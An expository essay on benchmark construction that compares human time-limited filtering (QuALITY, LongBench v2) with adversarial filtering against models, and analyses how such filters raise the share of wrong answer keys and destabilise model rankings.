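A question can defeat a hurried reader without requiring an understanding of the whole passage, though the builders hoped that HARD questions would require it. Suppose the story of Marta's boat ran to 5,000 tokens, with the bare wood on page two and the handover of the key on page nine. A hurried reader searches for "key", finds the remark about dry paint and picks A, that the brother had finished the job. The evidence against A is a single sentence seven pages earlier. If A were instead "She wanted him to sell the boathouse," with the same passage and evidence, most hurried readers would probably choose B because nothing else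 looks likely, and the question would become EASY.

The published figures help show whether wider reading or better distractors accounts for more of the HARD subset. The first three rows of the table come from people who read the whole passage during untimed validation, and the fourth comes from three new readers per question on a sample of 20 passages. The model's EASY score is not published, but it can be calculated using its overall score of 55.4% and the number of HARD questions in the test portion, 1,044 out of 2,128.

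| | HARD | EASY |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to need a third of the passage or more | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| Judged to need at least a long paragraph or two | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Judged to have one clear answer | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| Human accuracy | 89.1% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy of the best model in 2021 | 46.1% | about 64% |
| Human-model gap, in points | 43 | about 33 |

The ratings in the first row differ too little for wide reading to explain the model's 18-point drop in accuracy on HARD questions. The share of questions rated as needing a third of the passage is 4.4 points higher for HARD questions. Even if the model had failed every such question and answered all the others correctly, this difference would lower its score by only 4.4 points. Readers hardly agreed on the ratings, and such noise makes a real difference look smaller than it is. But even a true difference three times as large, about 13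 points, would fall short of the 18-point drop.

The options account for more of the gap between EASY and HARD questions. A model given only the questions and options, not the passage, also scored about ten points lower on HARD questions. The order of the timed task probably contributes to this. Readers studied the options for as long as they liked before the clock started, and guessed when their search failed. Whenever the right answer looked more sensible than the others, enough of them guessed it to make the question EASY. So the HARD subset collects questions whose options don't give the answer away, whether or not they need much reading.

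Later models are useful here because many can read the whole passage at once without searching for the relevant part. A January 2024 entry on QuALITY's leaderboard used a version of GPT-3.5 that could read about 16,000 tokens at once, roughly three times the length of the average passage. It scored 64.3% on HARD questions and, by the same arithmetic as before, about 85% on EASY ones. If the only problem with HARD questions had been finding the evidence, this model should have scored about the same on both. It may still have had trouble combining evidence from distant parts of the passage, which is a narrower version of the wide-reading explanation and harder to rule out.

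HARD and EASY questions differ little in subject, and similar proportions of each begin with "what", "why" and "how". In a sample of 500 that the researchers classified by hand, the clearest contrasts were in small categories. Phrase-completion questions were mostly EASY (12 against 3), and readers can search for a phrase. Questions with "not" or "except" were more often HARD (13 against 6), perhaps because the reader must check several options instead of one. The kind of passage mattered more. Of the questions on Project Gutenberg stories, 55% were HARD, compared with 40% for *Slate* magazine articles and 26% for the other nonfiction. As a result, 82% of the HARD questions are about fiction, compared with 68% of the EASY ones.

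Research on reading gives another reason not to treat HARD as a measure of how much of the text a question depends on. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, tracked people's eyes as they read under time pressure. With less time, readers skipped more words, went back to earlier text less often, and did worse on multiple-choice questions. *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance* cites earlier findings that skimming harms comprehension of unimportant information more than of important information. Someone who skims a story may therefore be able to answer a question about its main point, even if the question depends on the whole text. That question would count as EASY, while one about a minor detail that the text describes with an unexpected word could count as HARD.

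Readers were also more likely to call a HARD question ambiguous or unanswerable than an EASY one (7.2% against 4.9%). The voting rule partly explains this. If a question has two equally good answers and every timed reader finds both and picks one at random, it has an even chance of becoming HARD, however easy the answers were to find. Flawed questions can also look hard when difficulty is measured from models' answers. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of a set of school mathematics problems from the answers of 5,000 models. About 1% of the problems had faulty reference answers, and these were among the hardest by a wide margin.

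New readers made about 18 errors on roughly 165 HARD questions and about 6 on roughly 202 EASY ones. Whether those errors were misreadings or disagreements with the answer key, human accuracy was eight points lower on the HARD questions. The model's accuracy was 18 points lower, so the gap between humans and the model grew by only about ten points. With so few human errors, chance alone could move that increase by about seven points in either direction, so the increase is probably real but its size is uncertain.

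The evidence favours the explanation based on distractors. Questions labelled HARD are mainly ones that people can neither guess from the options nor look up quickly, and only a minority of them require a large part of the passage. A builder could separate the two effects directly by adding a group of people who answer without seeing the passage. Questions that this group gets right are guessable, and questions that it misses but the timed readers get right are easy to look up.

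### Limits on time and expertise in other tests

Other builders have used the same contrast between people with an advantage and people without one. GPQA, a set of 448 four-option science questions, limits expertise instead of time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour with the web, while specialists got 65%, or 74% leaving out questions that they later recognised as flawed. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders missed, much as HARD keeps those that careful readers get right and hurried ones miss. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese web-search test, had its question writers try one another's questions with ordinary search engines for up to ten minutes, and dropped the 76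 out of 480 that somebody solved. *LongBench v2* sets several time limits for its reviewers and also uses models to filter questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) set a minimum time instead, requiring people to search for at least two hours before they could give up. They solved 31% of its questions and 30% of those in an older test, which indicated that the answers to both were about equally hard to find.

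### Whether difficulty for people carries over to models

Because no model took part in the filtering, the HARD label could be tested on models that didn't exist at the time. Every system on QuALITY's leaderboard, last updated in September 2024, scored lower on the HARD subset than on the whole test. In June 2023, GPT-4 with a retrieval method called RAPTOR got 76.2% on HARD questions and about 89% on EASY ones. By then, however, the gap between humans and models was only about five points wider on HARD questions than on EASY ones, half the difference in 2021.

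In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) collected 4,340 questions on short passages and recorded how long people took to answer them. Answer time had almost no relation to the gap between human and model performance (a correlation of −0.06). This does not test QuALITY's method directly, because readers were not under time pressure and the passages were short enough to read in full. But it is a reason to doubt that questions that slow people down are also hard for models.

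Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult exam questions were for models and for students who had already taken them. They gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and ranked the questions by how many models got each one right. On 793 Cambridge reading questions, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the students' ranking. On 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, the correlation was 0.30. Among the third of the questions that students found hardest, 22% of the Cambridge questions and 26% of the SAT questions were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models.

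These students were taking ordinary exams, not skimming for 40 seconds, so a time limit might select more suitable questions. Still, a builder who filters only with people should expect many of the surviving questions to be easy for current models. Questions that people find easy and models fail were very rare in both sets. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share on which fewer than half the models succeeded was 0.4% for Cambridge and zero for the SAT.

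## Filtering against models

Questions that people find hard are often easy for current models, so other builders filter against the models themselves. This adversarial filtering takes from a few seconds of computing to months of expert work, depending on the version. The versions distort the resulting test in similar ways.

### Dropping what a model answers correctly

The simplest method is to give the draft test to one model once and discard the questions it answers correctly. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaTS-Bench* with questions about time series, which are sequences of measurements such as monthly sales. They used a program to generate about 4,000 multiple-choice questions of each kind, dropped those that Qwen 2.5 Omni answered correctly, and ended up with 910. On one task, matching a description to the right line graph, people scored 95% and the best of eleven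 other models scored 34%. But on three tasks that asked for a comparison of two series, Gemini 2.5 answered everything correctly and people scored between 85% and 95%, so filtering against one model had left many questions that another could answer.

Discarding questions costs little when a program writes them. If people write them for, say, $2 each and the adversary model answers 80% correctly, one question in five remains, so each remaining question costs $10. If the model answers 95% correctly, each remaining question costs $40.

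### AFLite

AFLite is a more elaborate filter, which researchers introduced in 2020 to build WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. It doesn't ask whether the adversary itself gets a question right. It looks for questions that many simple programs can solve using the adversary's internal representation of the text. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the dataset. Then use it to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
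2. Split the questions at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on the embeddings in one part and record its predictions for the other part. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
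5. Start again from step 2 with the questions that remain. Stop when a round removes fewer than the fixed number or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Suppose 40 classifiers answer a question they haven't trained on, and 34 are right. The question's score is 34/40 = 0.85, so a filter with a threshold of 0.75 removes it. If 22 are right, the score is 0.55 and the question stays for the next round, in which new classifiers train on the dataset without the most predictable questions.

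In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter test questions. They trained the classifiers only on training questions and removed every test question that reached the threshold, with no limit per round. They ran this with 18 adversary models on four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

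The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (chance is 33%). The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

AFLite needs no extra writers or readers, but it needs a very large supply of questions. For Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, Phang and colleagues used 5,000 training questions just to prepare the adversary. QuALITY, which uses long passages, has 6,737 questions in all, so a builder working with such passages could hardly use AFLite in this form.

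### Writing against a live model

In model-in-the-loop writing, the writer sees at once whether a model answers the question and earns a reward if it fails. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues used this method in *Beat the AI* (2020) to collect questions in the style of SQuAD. They built one set against each of three increasingly strong adversary models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues later tested a range of models, which generally scored lower on the sets written against stronger adversaries.

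Sugawara and colleagues directly compared multiple-choice questions written with and without an adversary. They took short passages from seven sources: children's stories, Project Gutenberg fiction, *Slate* articles, the school exams in RACE, graduate admission exams, and Wikipedia articles on science and on the arts. To qualify, crowdworkers had to answer at least four of five exam questions correctly and then write two trial questions. About the top half of them went on to write for the study, which randomly assigned them to work with or without an adversary. Each source accounts for 620 of the 4,340 questions, half from each method.

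The adversary was UnifiedQA, the stronger model in the earlier trial of writing protocols. Writers earned $2 per question and another $1 if the model got it wrong. After three failed attempts to fool the model, they could submit the question anyway. Five other workers then answered each question. Two of their answers were used to validate the question, and the majority answer among the other three was used for the human score. A question was valid if at least one of the two validators agreed with the writer, and high-agreement if both did.

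| Accuracy in % | Standard, all valid | Adversarial, all valid | Standard, high-agreement | Adversarial, high-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| UnifiedQA, the adversary | 72.4 | 27.1 | 75.9 | 29.0 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6 | 67.4 | 85.2 | 70.5 |
| Gap between people and the eight models, in points | 7.5 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |

UnifiedQA, the adversary, lost 45 points, the eight other models lost 14 and people lost 3, so less than a third of the difficulty for UnifiedQA carried over to the other models. UnifiedQA's 27.1% is roughly the share of questions for which a writer ran out of attempts, so it has little to do with the model's reading ability. The eight other models were four copies of RoBERTa with different random starting points and four versions of DeBERTa, so they are less varied than their number suggests. All eight date from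 2019 to 2021.

Even so, the method more than doubled the gap. The increase was larger on high-agreement questions (12.7 points) than on all valid ones (10.8), so ambiguity can't account for it. The method was also cheap. If about 73% of adversarial questions earned the bonus, a writer's average pay rose from $2.00 to $2.73. The five checks cost another $2 with either method. The main drawback was lower agreement, with 62.7% of adversarial questions reaching high agreement, compared with 68.7% of standard ones.

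Passage length and word rarity had almost no correlation with the gap between human and model scores (0.01 and 0.02), although Sugawara and colleagues had expected harder passages to produce harder questions. Grade level, estimated with a standard readability formula, had a correlation of −0.08, so the gap was very slightly smaller for more difficult text. The gap did vary by source. On high-agreement questions, it ranged from 11.0 points for *Slate* to 21.1 for the children's stories, and it was larger for the school exams (18.8) than for the graduate exams (14.8). People did best on texts that were easy to read, but the models' scores followed no such pattern. For short passages, at least, test builders have no reason to look for difficult prose, which mostly lowers human scores.

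### Rewriting until several models fail

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used expert writers and a stricter standard of failure. Language-technology researchers wrote each question, tried it on models and revised it until several models failed repeatedly. For the core set, SEAL-0, they kept a question only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both and Llama 4 Scout all failed it across 10 to 15 attempts, with and without web access. The questions are about facts for which a web search returns conflicting or useless pages, so they test searching more than reading.

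Six researchers spent eight months producing 254 questions, of which 111 qualified for SEAL-0. Each question took more than an hour on average, and the writers discarded many ideas because the models could handle them.

The OpenAI models used as filters scored 0.0% on SEAL-0 because Pham and colleagues kept only questions those models failed. The questions were also hard for other models of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 14.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 never scored above 5.4%. GPT-5, released after the test, reached 43.2% with search, but the published answers may have helped, since Pham and colleagues could not keep it from finding them.

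SealQA's questions, produced over eight months to defeat models, don't meet the other requirement, that people can answer them. Five researchers who had not written any of the questions tried 50 from the full set of 254, with 15 minutes for each and free use of Google. They averaged 38.8%, and 50.4% when given five pages that included the right one. The best model at the time got 28.0%.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to whole tasks in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They redesigned each of 23 reasoning tasks until two reference models, both versions of Gemini, scored below 70% on it. One task asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer had no effect because the model was solving them with a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which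 the code could not evaluate. Unlike selecting the questions that models fail, redesigning a task does not favor questions with wrong answer keys, because every question the new design produces stays in the test.

### Wrong keys among the survivors

When a builder does select the individual questions a model fails, the share of faulty questions rises, as in the earlier example with 100 drafts, where the model matched a quarter of the wrong keys. Suppose instead that the model never matches a wrong key, and that 50 of 1,000 drafts have one. All 50 count as failures and stay in the test. If the model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the other 190 also stay, and the share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 50/240, or about 21%. If it answers 95% correctly, only 47 or 48 sound questions stay, and about 51% of the test has wrong keys.

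*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the general formula θ = π*c*/*f*, where π is the share of wrong keys before filtering, θ is the share afterwards, *c* is the share of wrongly keyed questions that survive, and *f* is the share of all questions that survive. In the example with the 80% adversary, θ = 0.05 × 1/0.24 = 0.21. The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of a quarter, so *c* is 0.75.

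| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Share of wrong keys if none match | Share if a quarter match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 190 | 21% | 16% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% | 28% |
| 95% | about 48 | 51% | 44% |
| 99% | about 10 | 84% | 80% |

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with one label each. People have since relabelled its 50,000 test images and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. The labels were wrong for 28% of the images that a single common classifier got wrong, and for 61% of the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were the kind a builder of a hard test wants, with a correct label, one labelled object, and no classifier naming anything that was in the image.

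Guo's figures imply that only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived filtering by all 66 classifiers, because at least one classifier usually gave the same wrong label. Assuming that every wrong key survives is therefore too pessimistic in this case. Most of the surviving images were still wrongly labelled, because fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived.

There is less evidence from text, but it is similar. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A large model gave the official label a probability below about 0.7% in 45 cases, and 75% of those labels were wrong. Raising the cutoff to about 5% gave 136 cases, of which 67% had wrong labels.

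Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, admitted only questions that the leading models of its time had failed. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists check each question and answer. They also compared the answers with several attempts by leading models, and their own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

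The share of the exam that was wrong may be lower than 73%, because the uncertain group includes questions that the checkers lacked the expertise to settle. The models' attempts were also used to help decide what to correct, so some of the gain may come from changing answers to be closer to the models' own. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the exam with the questions its filter had rejected, so the audit can't show how many of the faults the filter caused. It does show that part of the models' measured shortfall on this widely used exam came from mistakes in the exam itself.

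It is also hard to tell which of HellaSwag's flaws come from filtering. Each question describes a scene in a sentence or two and asks for the most plausible continuation. Its builders had a program write the wrong continuations, then used strong adversary models to filter out the easy ones. A continuation that survives this filter may do so because it is also a good answer. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) lists questions with several fitting answers among HellaSwag's faults, along with bad grammar, nonsensical text and answers that a reader can infer without the description. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example in which a man stands in front of a running track and looks into the distance. The possible endings include raising an arm and walking off the track, and yelling to an audience with both arms up. *BenchMarker* also found many questions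 with more than one correct answer in HellaSwag, the older test on which GoldenSwag is based. But some of the grammar errors probably come from the video captions and how-to articles that supplied the text, rather than from the filter.

### Failures that were bad luck

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model can miss a question it would get right on another try. Suppose a model solves every question in a draft test with probability 0.7. On one run through 1,000 questions it fails about 300, and the builder keeps those, so the model's recorded score on the new test is zero. On a second run, however, it solves 70% of them, about 210. The filter has removed about 700 questions without making the test any harder.

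Requiring more failures doesn't help in this case, because all the questions are equally hard for the model. It fails about 27 questions three times in a row, and still solves 70% of those on the next try. Repetition helps when difficulty varies. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, which also averages 70%. One run leaves 300 questions, including 25 easy ones the model missed by chance, and it solves 49% of the 300 on a second run. Requiring three failures leaves about 83 questions, nearly all from the harder half, and the model solves 45% of them on the next run.

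Running the adversary again on the surviving questions shows whether it fails them consistently or missed them by chance. If its score returns to its level before filtering, most of the misses were chance. The 10 to 15 attempts in SealQA protect well against this, since a model that solves a question three times in ten would fail all of ten attempts only about 3% of the time. One pass by one model, as in CaTS-Bench, protects much less. In Guo's experiment, failures were mostly stable. When the 66 classifiers saw new crops of the images they had all missed, they gave the official label for only 0.7% of them.

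### Unfair scores and unstable rankings

A test built from one model's failures is unfair to that model. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, almost every model dropped in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same underlying pretrained model. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose. The tested model and the filter model had been trained further separately, so the penalty applied to other models built on the same pretrained model as well as to the filter model itself.

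Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty in ANLI, a test of sentence inference for which people wrote examples meant to fool a model, in three rounds. RoBERTa was that model in the second and third rounds. Most of the models they tried on those two rounds did about as well as chance, but RoBERTa did clearly worse than chance.

The order of the remaining models also changed with the choice of adversary. With the strongest adversaries, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so a few answers could move a model several places. Rankings on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA were more stable, and stronger models still tended to rank higher. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability is unavoidable, because if a filter leaves only questions that nobody can answer, all models are guessing and their order is random.

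CaTS-Bench is a more extreme case. Zhou and colleagues defend their filter by showing that five other models scored 5 to 29 points lower on questions Qwen had missed (the hard set) than on a sample of those it had answered correctly (the easy set). But the ranking of the five models almost exactly reversed between the two sets. InternVL 2.5 was best on the easy set, with 72%, and worst on the hard set, with 43%. Llama 3.2 was fourth on the easy set, with 54%, and first on the hard set, with 49%. Perhaps models that succeed where Qwen does also fail where it does. The five hard-set scores are only six points apart, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but either way the hard set can't be used to tell which of the five is best.

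Disputed labels add to the instability. MNLI and SNLI include five annotators' individual votes for each test example. Annotators agreed less on the examples AFLite kept as the adversary got stronger, but they agreed very strongly on the examples it removed in the first round. The votes can't show whether the remaining examples were wrongly labelled, truly ambiguous, or just hard enough that careless annotators made mistakes. In each case, model comparisons come to depend on the examples that people agree on least.

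### Whole kinds of question can disappear

Bowman and Dahl argue that a model's failures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. One of their objections is that a test filtered against a model, the adversary, leaves out whatever that model already does well. This omission can determine which model ranks first. Suppose the adversary misses 100 of 1,000 questions, all about the order of events, and correctly answers every question containing a negation. A rival model answers every question about the order of events correctly but misses 100 questions with negations. Both score 90% on the full test. On a test made of the adversary's failures, the adversary scores zero and the rival 100%, because the filter has removed every question the rival would miss.

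Researchers who want to top the ranking could exploit this. Bowman and Dahl suggest that one way is to train a new model without any of the adversary's training text, so that the two models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Sugawara and colleagues' questions show some of this narrowing. Writers working against the adversary tended toward generic questions such as "which of the following is correct?" They also seem to have learned that it often got questions about numbers wrong. Writers without an adversary produced a more balanced mix, with more "why" and "how" questions. Here the narrowing comes from people looking for a reliable way to earn a dollar, so it can happen without a program discarding questions by type.

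Defenders of filtering reply that current models are so alike that one model's failures are a fair guide to the others'. Kazemi and colleagues argue this for BIG-Bench Extra Hard. They concede that the choice of reference models biases the test toward certain kinds of failure and that comparing those models with others may be unfair, but they expect the unfairness to disappear once newer versions of the reference models replace them. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 70% on only 4 of the 23 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on only 3, although neither had been a reference model. Zhou and colleagues' evidence that five other models did worse on the filtered questions supports the same reply.

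These results counter the claim that a filtered test is hard only for its adversary. They don't establish that it is a good test, because wrong answer keys would also lower every model's score. Human accuracy on the same questions is better evidence. In the comparison by Sugawara and colleagues, people lost only two points on high-agreement questions while the eight models lost nearly fifteen, and wrong keys would have lowered both scores. The results also do little to address the objection about coverage. If all current models handle negation well, a test without negation is equally hard for all of them, but it won't detect a later model that handles negation badly.

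Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial methods in occasional competitions that measure how hard it is, for each of several models, to find valid questions that the model gets wrong. Each model has its own adversarial search, so none is disadvantaged by being the only target. They would run these competitions alongside an ordinary, unfiltered test.

### Limiting the damage

Using several adversaries makes a test less dependent on the peculiarities of one. They should come from different families, since models from the same family tend to fail on the same questions. Phang and colleagues suggest combining varied adversaries or weighting questions by how many adversaries miss them, though they warn that this takes more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed labels. It could even make that problem worse. In Guo's experiments, each time additional classifiers halved the number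 of surviving images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. The factor was 1.49 when the builder instead required repeated failures from one classifier. Both safeguards, against bias and against luck, therefore make it more important to check the answer keys. *LongBench v2* combined a three-model filter with human review.

Human checkers should do at least part of their work after the filter. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong keys and mistakenly reject 5% of sound questions. After an 80% adversary, they reduce the share of wrong keys from 21% to about 5%. After a 95% adversary, the same checkers leave 18%, and they would need to catch about 95% of the wrong keys to reach 5%. On these assumptions, checking all 1,000 drafts before filtering would give the same results. But only 98 questions remain after the 95% adversary, so with the same total number of readings, each question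 could have ten times as many readers.

Two of the tests in Guo's study suggest that checking items after filtering can work. ImageNet-A's builders collected photographs that a classifier got wrong, then had people select clear images of a single object. One annotator who relabelled a sample without seeing the official labels found about 10% of those labels wrong, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. The filter may also have helped, because it let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, and in Guo's replays this restriction kept the share of wrong labels well below the usual curve. For the second test, AdVQA, people wrote questions about pictures to defeat a model. Guo expected it to have more disputed answers than an ordinary set of such questions but found fewer.

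People checking a test for errors can start with the questions that almost no model answers correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for three statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions. Reviewers took each question that at most one model had answered correctly and checked it against the original exam materials. They found two wrong answer keys, both in the same set of 25 questions. The other questions they checked were genuinely difficult, needed a picture, or referred to an earlier question that the model had not seen.

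Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to filter mathematics and science questions used to train a model, not to test one. The company dropped any question on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because the answer key was then more likely to be wrong. One attempt by each model is too few to apply this rule reliably. Of the same 1,000 drafts, 50 have wrong keys. If the strong model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, the weak one answers 80%, and each independently matches a quarter of the wrong keys, the rule drops about 38 sound questions and 9 faulty ones, leaving 41 wrong keys. Repeated attempts would give a better estimate of which model does better on each question.

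A test builder could go further and keep only questions on which the strong model beats the weak one. Such questions separate models well, and the strong model's agreement with their answer keys is some evidence that the keys are correct. But the strong model can already answer these questions at least some of the time, so the rule excludes questions that people can answer and every model fails. Reflection accepted that loss when it filtered training tasks that involve operating a computer through typed commands. It discarded any task that a strong model could not solve in a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

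Finally, the headline score should not come from the models used as filters. Phang and colleagues recommend measuring difficulty with a wide range of other models instead. A builder can also publish a random sample of the unfiltered questions, checked in the same way as the rest, so that users can see which skills the filter removed and whether the ranking of models changes. Zhou and colleagues released their full pool of 38,400 questions as well as the 7,000 hard ones. Where careful readers still disagree after checking, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes and scoring a model on how well it predicts the spread of human answers, instead of requiring a single correct answer to each question.

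## Using both filters at once: LongBench v2

*LongBench v2*, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, applies a model filter and a human filter in sequence. In 2024 the project hired 97 people who held or were studying for degrees at top universities. Most were between 20 and 26, and the most common subjects were computer science, law and economics. All of them could write questions, and 24, chosen by subject and year of study, also reviewed other people's questions. These 24 reviewers are the "human experts" whose score the paper compares with the models'.

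### One question's path through the pipeline

The builders wanted documents that the question writers had read or used themselves, and advised against famous ones because models might have been trained on them. Suppose a student uploads a little-known detective novel of 70,000 words. The platform converts the file to plain text and rejects it if it has fewer than 8,192 words or overlaps heavily with an earlier upload. The student then writes a question with four options, marks the right one and gives the evidence for it.

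The first version of the question asks who was in the library at nine o'clock. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash all answer correctly within about a minute, so the platform sends it back as too easy. The second version asks who poisoned the colonel, which the novel never states outright. One model gets it wrong, which is enough for the question to go on to a reviewer.

The reviewer first checks that the question isn't a forbidden kind, such as one that requires counting, looking at pictures or using outside knowledge. The reviewer then downloads the novel, starts the clock and looks for the answer, using the search function freely. Searching for "poison" leads to the right option in two and a half minutes. A question the reviewer answers correctly within three minutes also counts as too easy, so the student has to revise it again.

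For the third version, the student replaces the weak distractors with suspects who also had access to the poison. Two models now answer incorrectly. The reviewer picks the wrong suspect after 11 minutes, sees the marked answer and the evidence, and agrees that the marked answer is correct, so the question enters the test. If it had kept failing the checks, the builders would have dropped it after five revisions.

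Writers earned 100 yuan, about $14, for each question that passed and nothing for the rest. They got another 20 yuan if the document had more than 32,000 words, 40 if it had more than 64,000, or 50 if it had more than 128,000. They got a further 50 if at least two of the models failed and the reviewer couldn't solve the question within 10 minutes. The detective question would earn its writer 190 yuan.

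LongBench v2 paid the only reviewer 25 yuan per question and the writer at least four times as much, whereas QuALITY spent at least twice as much on checking a question as on writing it. Collecting the LongBench v2 questions took more than two months and cost about 100,000 yuan. That is roughly $27 for each of the final 503 questions, three times the cost of a QuALITY question.

### What the filters removed and how good the keys are

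The model filter was probably mild, because a question was rejected only if all three small models answered it correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3% on the finished test. If each model had answered 35% of the drafts correctly, independently of the others, all three would have been right on about 4%. Models tend to succeed on the same questions, so the real share was probably higher, but the builders don't report it. Because it removes so few sound questions, such a filter also raises the proportion of wrong answer keys much less than one that keeps only questions the models get wrong.

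Reviewers turned down 15% of the submissions that reached them: 7% as too easy, 4% as unsuitable and 4% for a wrong answer.

As a final check, the builders examined 70 questions themselves and found 68 completely correct. They put the error rate at about 3%, though a sample of 70 is compatible with a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. They also searched Google for the answers and couldn't find 67 of the 70 within 15 minutes.

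LongBench v2's answer keys have weaker support than QuALITY's, which several readers had to choose without seeing the writer's label. The LongBench v2 reviewer failed to choose the keyed answer on 233 of the 503 questions, and those keys stayed because the reviewer accepted them after seeing evidence the writer had selected. A reviewer who has spent ten minutes with a 50,000-word document can't easily know whether another page contradicts that evidence. The builders' own check has the same weakness, because they judged each answer from the same evidence.

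### The human score of 53.7%

One reviewer answered each question, and 270 of the 503 answers were correct, which gives 53.7%. (The paper's conclusion gives the human score as 50.1%, but that is GPT-4o's score.)

Reviewers had far too little time to read the documents. At 250 words a minute, someone would cover only 7% of the median document, which has 54,000 words, in 15 minutes. Reviewers had to search instead, as QuALITY's timed readers did in 45 seconds. After 15 minutes they could click "I don't know the answer", which they did on 8% of the questions, and the builders counted these as wrong. Scoring them at 25%, the expected result of a blind guess, would make the human score 55.7%.

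Most reviewers stopped well before 15 minutes. On the 50 questions about several academic papers, their median time was about six minutes and they got 22% right, slightly below chance. They earned the same 25 yuan whether they were right or wrong, while QuALITY's untimed readers earned a bonus for matching the majority. The builders made random checks and could cancel all the pay of a reviewer who repeatedly failed them, but this guards against blatant clicking more than against giving up early.

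The human score also comes from the reviewers who filtered the questions, and a person used as a filter shouldn't supply a test's headline score any more than a model should. If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer and the answer didn't count toward the score, but a wrong answer in that time did count and the question could stay. These rules applied even when the reviewer guessed blindly.

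The rejection figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the 503 final questions are the 85% of submissions that reviewers passed, there were about 592 submissions, and reviewers answered about 41 of them correctly in under three minutes. Adding these 41 to both the correct answers and the total gives 311 out of 544, or 57.2%. This suggests that the filter lowered the human score by three or four points, and the time limit probably lowered it by much more. The 57.2% isn't comparable with the models' published scores, because the models would probably have done well on those 41 questions too.

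### Easy and hard questions

LongBench v2 divides its questions into 192 easy ones and 311 hard ones. The experts' scores on the two parts look strange compared with the models' scores.

| Accuracy in % | All 503 | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 53.7 | 100 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.1 | 57.4 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 57.7 | 66.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 63.3 | 75.0 | 56.1 |

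Under the published definition, a question is hard if at least two of the three filter models failed it and the reviewer couldn't solve it within 10 minutes. All others are easy. This definition doesn't guarantee a human score of 100% on easy questions, because a question that two models answered correctly counts as easy even if the reviewer got it wrong.

A footnote on the *LongBench v2* leaderboard gives a different rule, under which the easy part contains only questions that the experts answered correctly within 10 minutes. The experts therefore score 100% on the 192 easy questions by definition. They also answered 78 of the 311 hard questions correctly, for a total of 270 out of 503, or 53.7%. If the footnote gives the whole rule, they took more than 10 minutes on each of those 78. In that case, their 25.1% on the hard questions is close to the 25% expected from guessing only by coincidence.

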